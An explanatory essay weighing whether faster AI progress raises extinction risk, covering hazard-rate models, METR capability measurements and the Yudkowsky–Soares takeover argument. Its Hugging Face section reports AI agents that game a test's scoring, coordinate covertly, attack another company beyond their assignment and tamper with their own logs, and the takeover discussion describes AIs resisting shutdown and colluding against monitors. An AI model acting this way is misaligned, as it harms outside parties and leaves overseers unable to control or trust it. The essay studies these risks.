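# Would faster AI make human extinction or a single dominant AGI more likely, and is there a case for a middle speed?

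## What is the dispute over the speed of AI about?

The dispute over the speed of artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether companies and governments should advance the technology as fast as they can, slow it down, or stop it. Campaigners asked for a pause as early as 2023. The argument grew much sharper in 2026, as AI systems took on more of the research that produces their successors. Most of it concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, and superintelligence is AI that can do nearly all of that work far better than the best people.

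The case for slowing down rests on two fears. The first is that faster AI brings humanity's self-destruction closer. The worst outcome is called an existential catastrophe, which includes human extinction but also a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape a good future, even if everyone survives. People could cause one by misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, could also cause one.

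The other fear is that a single AGI takes control before anyone can respond. People who fear this usually have in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces the next, better AI. A company whose AI speeds up its research gets a better AI sooner, which speeds up the research again, and a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it. A person can hold either fear without the other, because one AGI could take control without anyone dying, and humanity could destroy itself without any one system having pulled ahead.

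An argument against both views is that slowness is itself dangerous. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and lost his father to a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Every year without such cures is a year of background risk, the chance of death or catastrophe from causes that successful advanced AI might remove. Amodei also worries that a country that declines to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, but still calls it "reckless" to build too fast.

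The evidence suggests that the two sides disagree mainly about forecasts and causes, not about whether progress or survival matters more. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the chains of reasoning behind opinions that guests voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over what will happen and what causes what. For example, the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether anyone could recover from a failure. LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly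 for any single actor to keep a decisive advantage. If he is right, there is much less reason to fear a single dominant AGI. Podcast guests are hardly a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give on air may not be why they hold their views. Still, evidence can help narrow a dispute about causes and forecasts, provided both sides can state the danger in the same units.

### Adding up danger over time

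The usual measure of risk is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a simple example in which the hazard stays at 1 percent a month for a year. Adding up the twelve months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is slightly lower, about 11 percent, because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened already. A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

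Cumulative hazard and probability are nearly equal when risks are small, and people often treat them as the same thing, but they diverge over longer periods. Ten years at 1 percent a month make a cumulative hazard of 1.2, which is too high to be a probability; the formula converts it to a chance of about 70 percent. The formula can also convert a probability into a cumulative hazard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a worked example in which moving in 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan reads that catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control. The cumulative hazard is then 1.386, or an average of nearly 8 percent a month. The 75 percent is an unmeasured judgement, but once converted it can be compared with, say, a proposed limit of 1 percent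 a month.

The source of the hazard matters as much as its size. State risk is danger that builds up with every year spent at a given level of technology. A family living on a flood plain, for example, faces another chance of a flood each year and can reduce its total risk by leaving sooner. Transition risk is the danger of moving to a new level of technology. It is like the risk of surgery, which the patient faces whether the operation happens this month or next.

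Gan calls these two dangers state hazard and step hazard and credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For AI, the state hazard is that a model already in use can act against its developers' intentions, and each month gives it more chances to do so. The step hazard comes from training a stronger model, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. Gan treats the step hazard as depending on how much capability increases, not how fast.

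Slower progress spreads the same gains over more months, so it adds state risk and, by itself, removes no transition risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the state hazard is 0.5 percent a month and the move to the next level adds a hazard of 0.10. If the move takes a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.16 and the chance of catastrophe is about 15 percent. If it takes two years and nobody learns anything in the meantime, the chance rises to about 20 percent. But if the slower schedule lets safety researchers halve both hazards throughout, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Much of the argument about speed is therefore about what people would do with the extra time and how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan points out that nobody has measured that reduction in units of hazard.

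### Three meanings of acceleration

People use "acceleration" for three different changes, and often switch between them. Suppose that, without intervention, AI would automate software engineering in 2030 and surpass top experts at almost everything in 2032.

Acceleration can mean reaching the same milestones sooner. For instance, two milestones expected in 2030 and 2032 might instead arrive in 2027 and 2029, still two years apart. Any cures would arrive three years earlier. Governments and safety researchers would have three fewer years to prepare, but the same two years to react once the critical period between the milestones began.

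Faster AI can also mean passing through each stage more quickly. For example, AI might still automate software engineering in 2030 but reach the next milestone six months later instead of two years later. The world would then spend less time exposed to half-understood systems, but developers would have only a quarter of the time to study each generation before the next appears. Recursive self-improvement in particular could cause this kind of acceleration, because each step shortens the next.

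It can also mean changing which technologies come first, without changing either date. A government might pay for rapid vaccine production now so that it is in place before AI can help an amateur design a pathogen. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development.

A person can want one of these and oppose another without contradiction. Someone might hope for AGI as early as possible but want the last steps towards it to go slowly, or might care little about dates but a great deal about the order in which things happen. An argument for one is also not necessarily an argument for another. For example, a good reason to get through a dangerous period quickly is not by itself a reason to enter it early.

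### How fast AI is moving in late 2026

The most cited measurement comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time humans took. The system's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

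Horizons have grown exponentially, doubling over roughly equal periods. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line, and it reports no evidence that the growth is slowing. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

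An 8-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI works unsupervised. METR notes that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An 8-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can replace an employee for a day. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer with little background, who would take longer than someone who knew the project.

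ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of the trend is therefore better established than the level of the horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, points out that increasing the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. This matters more for the history of the trend than for its present, since the best models passed that range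 some time ago.

It is less clear how broad the speed-up in AI progress is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. AI is easy to train in those fields because a computer can check the answers. The research group cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work without checkable answers.

Forecasts of what comes next rely heavily on a different piece of evidence, an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR examined Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who write for the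 AI Futures Project, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November 2026.

They changed their forecasts accordingly, and all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their simple extrapolations place the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their fuller model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate.

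These dates deserve some caution. The model was badly wrong recently and may be wrong again, in either direction, and the authors say they could not establish why it failed. The public also cannot check the main input. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it allowed several interpretations.

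The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasts of this kind are far too fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own daily work. Naam uses a stricter standard, 80 percent success, and a benchmark trend estimated from a general index of AI capability. By that estimate, the best AI of 1 September 2026 could handle tasks of 26.7 hours. The figure based on the companies' internal data is about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The gap is smaller when the same models are compared, but the benchmark estimates are still 33 and 41 times too high. Naam also finds that the length of tasks AI could handle in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

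A gap in level is unsurprising, since METR itself has found that AI does worse on messy tasks. The 80 percent standard is also strict, because no AI could meet it if more than a fifth of the jobs in a company's records were impossible for anyone. Naam discusses that objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two. The slower growth is the more serious challenge because it bears directly on whether AI is about to take over AI research, though a few months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend.

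Past forecasts give some reason to doubt predictions of slow progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This record counts against predictions of a sudden slowdown, but less against Naam's complaint, which is about what AI can do at work today.

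### Accelerate, stop or pace

People draw three broad conclusions from these facts. Some want developers to build advanced AI as quickly as they can, because they see delay as the greater danger. Others want to halt work on more capable systems, at least until developers can show that they know how to control them. Amodei proposes pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI improves without stopping it. These positions overlap. Lifland and colleagues, for example, would accept substantial pacing, but their ideal is an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

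## Would faster technological progress shorten the dangerous period or make it worse?

The most developed argument that speed can make humanity safer comes from economics. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that even people who care only about humanity's long-term survival should usually welcome faster technological progress, although it may temporarily raise the danger. They mean technology as a whole, from vaccines to nuclear weapons, and treat AI as one example. They define catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, so their model excludes a lasting dictatorship under which people lived tolerably.

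### Less time at each level of danger

Their simplest case has only state risk. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology a civilisation has reached, which they write as A. The obvious way to find the cumulative hazard is to add up the hazard year by year, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up level by level. The danger a civilisation runs at any level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time it spends there, and that time is one divided by the speed at which technology is advancing. In symbols:

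cumulative hazard = ∫ hazard(A) ÷ speed(A) dA

The integral covers every level of technology from today's upwards. If technology advances twice as fast at every level, the civilisation spends half as long at each one, so the integral halves.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a civilisation must pass through three 50-year stages before it is safe, with hazards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.40, which means a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. Doubling the speed halves the time spent in each stage, so the cumulative hazard falls to 0.20 and the chance of catastrophe to 18 percent. However, the people alive at the start do worse. In the first 50 years, the faster civilisation goes through both the first stage and the more dangerous second one, so its chance of catastrophe is 14 percent instead of 5. In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner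 note that concern for the short term can therefore justify slowing technology down. This reverses the usual picture, in which people worried about the distant future are the ones who want to slow down.

Faster progress shortens the dangerous period only if the speed-up lasts. If technology jumps ahead and then stalls until it is back on its old schedule, civilisation has only replaced time at an earlier level of technology with time at a later one, which increases the risk if the later level is more dangerous. A race to very capable AI followed by a long halt at that level could increase the risk in this way.

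Stopping permanently is the worst choice in this case. If the hazard stays constant and above zero, it adds up without limit, so a catastrophe eventually happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again, and after enough repeats it would fail to survive them. That could take a long time, though. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a civilisation has an even chance of lasting nearly 700 years. The argument is strong against permanent stagnation but much weaker against a pause of a year or two, which at that rate would add about a 0.1 or 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe.

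All this assumes that the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, and fast enough that the total hazard over time is finite. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and no temporary speed-up can prevent it, though a lasting increase in the rate of growth sometimes can. For example, if the hazard rate is 1/A, where A is the level of technology, the total is infinite when A grows in proportion to time but finite when A grows with the square of time.

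### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far suggests that the hazard will fall. Technology seems to have raised it over the past century, and anyone who wants to hurry through the dangerous period needs a reason to think it will end.

The first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019, proposes that people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because another holiday or a bigger car matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Existential risk then rises while a society is developing and falls once it is rich. Economists call the same pattern in pollution the environmental Kuznets curve, and Aschenbrenner's version is the existential risk Kuznets curve.

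In that draft, and in the 2020 working paper that followed, society divides its scientists and workers between consumption and safety, and population growth drives the whole economy. The outcome depends largely on how the hazard changes when consumption and safety spending grow in proportion. If the hazard falls, the outlook is good without any special effort. If it rises moderately, it follows the Kuznets curve, because society shifts resources towards safety in time. But if it rises steeply with the size of the economy and research has sharply diminishing returns, nothing can avert an eventual catastrophe.

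The 2024 version is simpler. Technology grows at a given rate, and each year a planner decides what share x of potential consumption people may enjoy. The planner gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky products or paying for such things as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger and β how strongly sacrifice reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, and halving consumption cuts it to a quarter.

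How much consumption the planner gives up for safety also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If it is 1.5, a typical estimate in macroeconomics, the dollar is worth a little over a third as much. While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner begins to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that, in this model, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. They also need β to be larger than α, which means a society could always reduce the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all its new capacity into safety. The planner can discount the future at an ordinary rate, so these results don't require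 unusual concern for future generations.

With such a planner in charge, acceleration helps in two ways besides saving time. It brings forward the time when people are rich and insist on safety. It also makes people stricter about safety today, because those who expect fast growth have a more valuable future to lose.

Faster technological progress improves humanity's chance of survival only slightly in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. The simulation starts in 1949 and assumes growth of 2 percent a year. They choose the constants so that today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year, an often-quoted figure from the Stern Review on climate change. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

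If making the leap added a 1.1 percent chance of catastrophe, a gain of that size would be gone. The AI Futures Project's worked example of a rapid AI transition has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The wealth effect is also slow. With the simulation's settings, the long-run hazard falls by about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve. Much faster growth would shorten that, but even then governments would have to turn new wealth into new safeguards as quickly as it arrived, as the planner in the model does.

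### When the danger comes from the change itself

The first draft tied danger to what an economy consumes and left out transition risk, the danger from new technology arriving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides give two examples of this risk, a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI with unknown but immediate effects. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the draft, one objection was that halting growth would itself reduce the hazard because no new dangerous technology would arrive.

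The 2024 version allows for it by adding speed to the hazard formula:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · (speed)^ζ · x^β

If policy stays fixed, the effect of speed on the total hazard depends on the exponent ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard in each year and halves the number of years, so the total does not change. Gan's step hazard is an example. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and halves the number of years, so the total doubles. If ζ is below 1, running several experiments at once is safer than running them one after another, so more speed lowers the total.

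For AI, there is some reason to suspect a value above 1. Developers who train each new model before anyone understands the last one know less at every step, and mistakes are harder to trace when several new systems arrive together. But this is a guess, and nobody has estimated the value.

Faster progress is less dangerous under a good regulator. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that once society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's values of β and γ, that threshold is 5 instead of 1. It is higher because the planner regulates more strictly during a burst of new dangers.

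There are two problems with taking comfort from this. First, the wider margin applies only once the sacrifices start, which in the simulation is about 25 years from now. Until then the threshold is still 1. Second, in the formula, one safety measure covers any number of experiments at once. That is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new pathogens, which works as well for ten laboratories as for one, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Testing a new AI model is probably more like the equipment, since most of the work has to be repeated for each model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that the formula exaggerates the benefit, and call this part of the paper "in no sense a thorough study".

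Popular accounts tend to omit these conditions. For example, Goff (2025), in *Scale and Existential Risk*, reports that acceleration improves the odds of long-term survival in all cases, even with transition risk. The original paper concludes that the effect of acceleration on transition risk is ambiguous, with or without good policy.

### The safest speed

If slow progress prolongs one danger and fast progress increases another, there should be a speed at which the total risk is lowest. The latest revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025) centres on this idea. Its abstract states that the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress makes people both richer and safer.

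According to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if the hazard rises more than proportionately with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate can be finite, which means growth can be too fast. The safest rate still stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Aschenbrenner took a less moderate position when presenting the 2020 paper to a general audience in *The Risks of Stagnation*, writing that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

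A small calculation shows how such a speed arises. The 2024 version does not add the two kinds of danger together, but its notation makes it easy to do so, with one term for state risk (ζ = 0) and one for transition risk that rises with the square of speed (ζ = 2). Let g be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. The hazard each year is then s + c·g², where s is the state risk and c sets the size of the transition risk. Call the progress that a year brings at today's speed one unit. At speed g a unit takes 1/g years, so the hazard per unit of progress is

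s/g + c·g

As speed rises, the first term falls and the second grows. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, at g = √(s/c). If s = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the safest speed is about 0.32 times today's. If s = 0.01 and c = 0.001, it is about 3.2 times today's.

| Speed (today = 1) | Hazard per unit of progress if s = 0.001 and c = 0.01 | Hazard per unit of progress if s = 0.01 and c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
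| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| 0.32 | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 3.2 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

At a speed of 0.1, for example, the 0.011 in the first column is the sum of 0.010 state risk and 0.001 transition risk.

At today's speed the total is the same in both columns, so knowing exactly how dangerous the present is would not settle whether to speed up or slow down. That depends on how much of the danger comes from the current state of technology and how much from the speed of change. Slowing down can also go too far. In the first column, cutting the speed to a tenth is exactly as dangerous as leaving it alone. But missing the safest speed by a factor of two, in either direction, raises the hazard by only a quarter.

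If transition risk were only proportional to speed, it would add the same amount to every row and leave the safest speed unchanged. The safest speed is also sensitive to the exponent ζ. With s = 0.001 and c = 0.01, lowering ζ from 2 to 1.1 raises the safest speed from a third of today's to exactly today's. 2PM concludes from the revision that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions", but in this example it only requires c to be larger than s, and nobody knows whether it is.

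### Speeding up AI is not speeding up everything

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results apply to moving faster along a fixed path, with every technology arriving sooner in the same order. They say that bringing risky inventions forward without the protective ones need not reduce the danger. In their counterexample, safeguards improve over time regardless of the level of technology. The hazard is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)², with t in years. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2, and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If A grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

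Laws, treaties and public understanding probably behave somewhat like those safeguards. If AI improves twice as fast, a parliament does not pass bills twice as fast. But AI is unusual because it could speed up research in most other sectors, including vaccines and AI safety. If it sped them all up equally, faster AI would come close to the even acceleration in the model. Epoch AI's caution about work without checkable answers is a reason to doubt that it would, since much of safety research and nearly all of politics is work of that kind.

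The planner is another weak point. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, that as of 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing such risks, or less than two dollars per million of world consumption. They think this greatly understates the real sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending that also guards against smaller disasters. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far less than they should even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Another objection, from the 2019 forum discussion that Aschenbrenner opened, is that rivalry can drive dangerous spending however rich societies become.

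Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology down would be safer only if policy failed badly and for a long time. That holds for state risk but not for transition risk, where speed can do harm even under a perfect regulator. Their argument also does not support combining fast AI with light regulation, because one of the main ways growth brings safety, in their account, is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

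### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will end. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that it will, but objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model makes consumption the source of the danger. If new technology is the source, a society that loses interest in consuming more has no reason to become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model survives this criticism, because in it technology raises the hazard directly and the planner can still reduce it. That answers the objection about consumption, but both models assume that safety spending can outpace new dangers forever, and no historical record could settle whether it can.

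If the danger never passes, speed cannot change whether humanity destroys itself, but it can change when. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord imagines moving all of civilisation's progress forward by one year, so that everything humanity would have had in 2031 arrives in 2030. The value of this change depends on what eventually ends humanity, although rising quality of life makes it look like a permanent benefit.

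If progress comes a year earlier, the effect depends on what ends humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, as it would with an asteroid or the ageing sun, humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the final, presumably much higher, quality. If progress itself causes the end, for instance through an invention that destroys its inventors, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses a year of life and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

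Faster progress can come out ahead even if it probably brings humanity's end closer. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, a 10 percent chance that the end date is fixed is enough to break even. Ord does not try to judge which possibility is more likely, and insists that the essay is not an argument against progress. His complaint is that historians and economists have shown how much progress improved people's lives without asking whether it also brings the end closer.

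This does not contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who are considering state risk, where skipping a year also means skipping that year's hazard. In Ord's bad case, a particular invention is fatal whenever it arrives, which is the most extreme form of transition risk. If the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, skipping a year means humanity gives up one year like the present and becomes about 0.1 percent more likely to enjoy everything that follows. That is a good exchange only if the rest of the future is worth more than about a thousand years like this one. People who expect a vast future and people who care mostly about the next few generations can therefore agree about every probability and still disagree about speed.

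Ord sees more promise in advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. He reasons that if advancing everything together would be harmful but advancing certain parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be even worse. Ord suspects that the good parts are moral and institutional progress, and that there might even be a case for delaying technological, economic and scientific progress.

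## How could faster AI lead humanity to destroy itself?

A single hazard rate combines very different dangers, and speed does not affect them all in the same way. AI could contribute to humanity's destruction in four main ways. People might lose control of a misaligned AI. Someone might use AI to carry out a biological or cyber attack. A sudden shift in power between states might start a war. People might also slowly lose their influence over the institutions that govern them.

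Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step on a route to extinction needs its own evidence. Even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places and some would probably adapt. Anyone who argues that extinction would follow therefore has to explain why nobody stops the process and why no group of survivors recovers.

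### Losing control of a misaligned AI

The best-known argument that superintelligence would cause human extinction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same case independently of the book. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and finds the danger serious but the conclusion unproven.

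The argument starts from the claim that companies can build superintelligence and that AI will not stall at the human level. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any person in three days. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* suggests that most people who are less worried than Yudkowsky don't believe anyone can or will build such a system. That belief is harder to hold now, because a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. The AI in the fictional takeover story in Yudkowsky's book can solve the same problem.

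Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require it. The chess program Stockfish has no desires, but it still counters whatever its opponent does. A far more capable system of this kind would treat attempts to switch it off or change its goals as obstacles, and money, computers and influence would help it achieve almost any goal. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen, but they think whether a capable AI seeks power depends on the system and the constraints on it.

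On this account, developers cannot choose the AI's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the AI's behaviour scores well, and nobody can read the goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction but left them craving ice cream. Kraus replies that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas developers can pause training, test the system and change course.

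Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence as surely as cavalry from 1825 would lose to a modern army. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, since laboratories can tighten their security, cheaper AI systems can monitor more capable ones, and new weapons may need slow physical experiments. There might also be billions of other AI agents with reasons to prevent a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side either, so they might cooperate with one another and exclude people.

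The last premise is that the first attempt has to work. Developers can safely test only an AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and methods that work on it may fail on the first one that could. Kraus doubts that there is such a sharp divide between the two. If capability grows in small steps, each generation of AI could help researchers make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust.

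*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) restates the book's case as four claims that must all be true. If each claim had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 66 percent chance. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively, which would require a chance of at least 97 percent for each claim. That is high confidence for claims about a technology nobody has built, but moderate doubt about every claim would still leave a very large risk.

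If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nearly all of this danger is transition risk, and speed by itself hardly matters, because building superintelligence with present methods would be as fatal in 2047 as in 2027. A 90 percent chance of extinction corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 2.3. If a slower schedule let researchers halve that hazard, the chance of extinction would still be 68 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent would require removing about 95 percent of the hazard. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want a global halt rather than a slower pace.

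Speed matters much more if Kraus is right that capability grows in small steps. In that case, faster AI increases the danger as well as bringing it forward, because developers have less time to learn from each generation. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap widens whenever AI improves faster than the means of control, though a widening gap is not necessarily unsafe.

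This route also carries state risk, because an AI system that is safe at first could fail later. Yampolskiy, one of the podcast guests whose reasoning Koçak and colleagues analysed, compares permanent AI safety to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages. Most of these agents had received an impossible task by mistake.

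About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. One agent became a coordinator and, in its active periods, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would help the group. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their assignment. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

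According to Gizmodo (2026), METR found no case in which an agent alerted OpenAI's researchers, though some agents declined to take part. OpenAI reportedly learned what had happened only after 16 July, when Hugging Face published an account of an attack from an unknown source.

METR's evidence is unusually direct but limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' step-by-step reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts also came from agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented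 dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

The incident supports two narrow parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but it does not confirm their prediction about superintelligence, because the agents were trying to get a passing score, not control of the world. It shows that training can produce systems that keep pursuing a goal past the limits set for them, and that agents that are supposed to work separately can work together to get around those limits. The second finding weakens the hope that a large population of AI agents would keep its own members in check, although nobody had asked these agents to act as monitors.

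For several days in July, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that its own agents had. This counts against Kraus's objection that intelligence agencies would not realistically blame human hackers for an AI's attacks, as they do in the book's takeover story. But Kraus was right that visible accidents can provoke a response. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its development of frontier AI while it strengthened its safeguards.

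Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that this was a major warning and might be the last one. A warning helps only if people have time to act on it before a failure they cannot recover from. METR published its account about six weeks after the attack, which was quick for an investigation of this size. If new generations of AI arrive every few weeks, developers will have replaced the systems involved before even a quick investigation is published.

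### Helping people attack

AI could also lead to catastrophe by doing exactly what its user wants. An attacker would need to gain a new ability from AI, turn it into a working attack, get past the defences, and cause harm that spreads faster than anyone can contain it. A cyber attack could do enormous damage but would be unlikely to kill everyone. An engineered disease is a more plausible cause of extinction because it could spread from person to person on its own.

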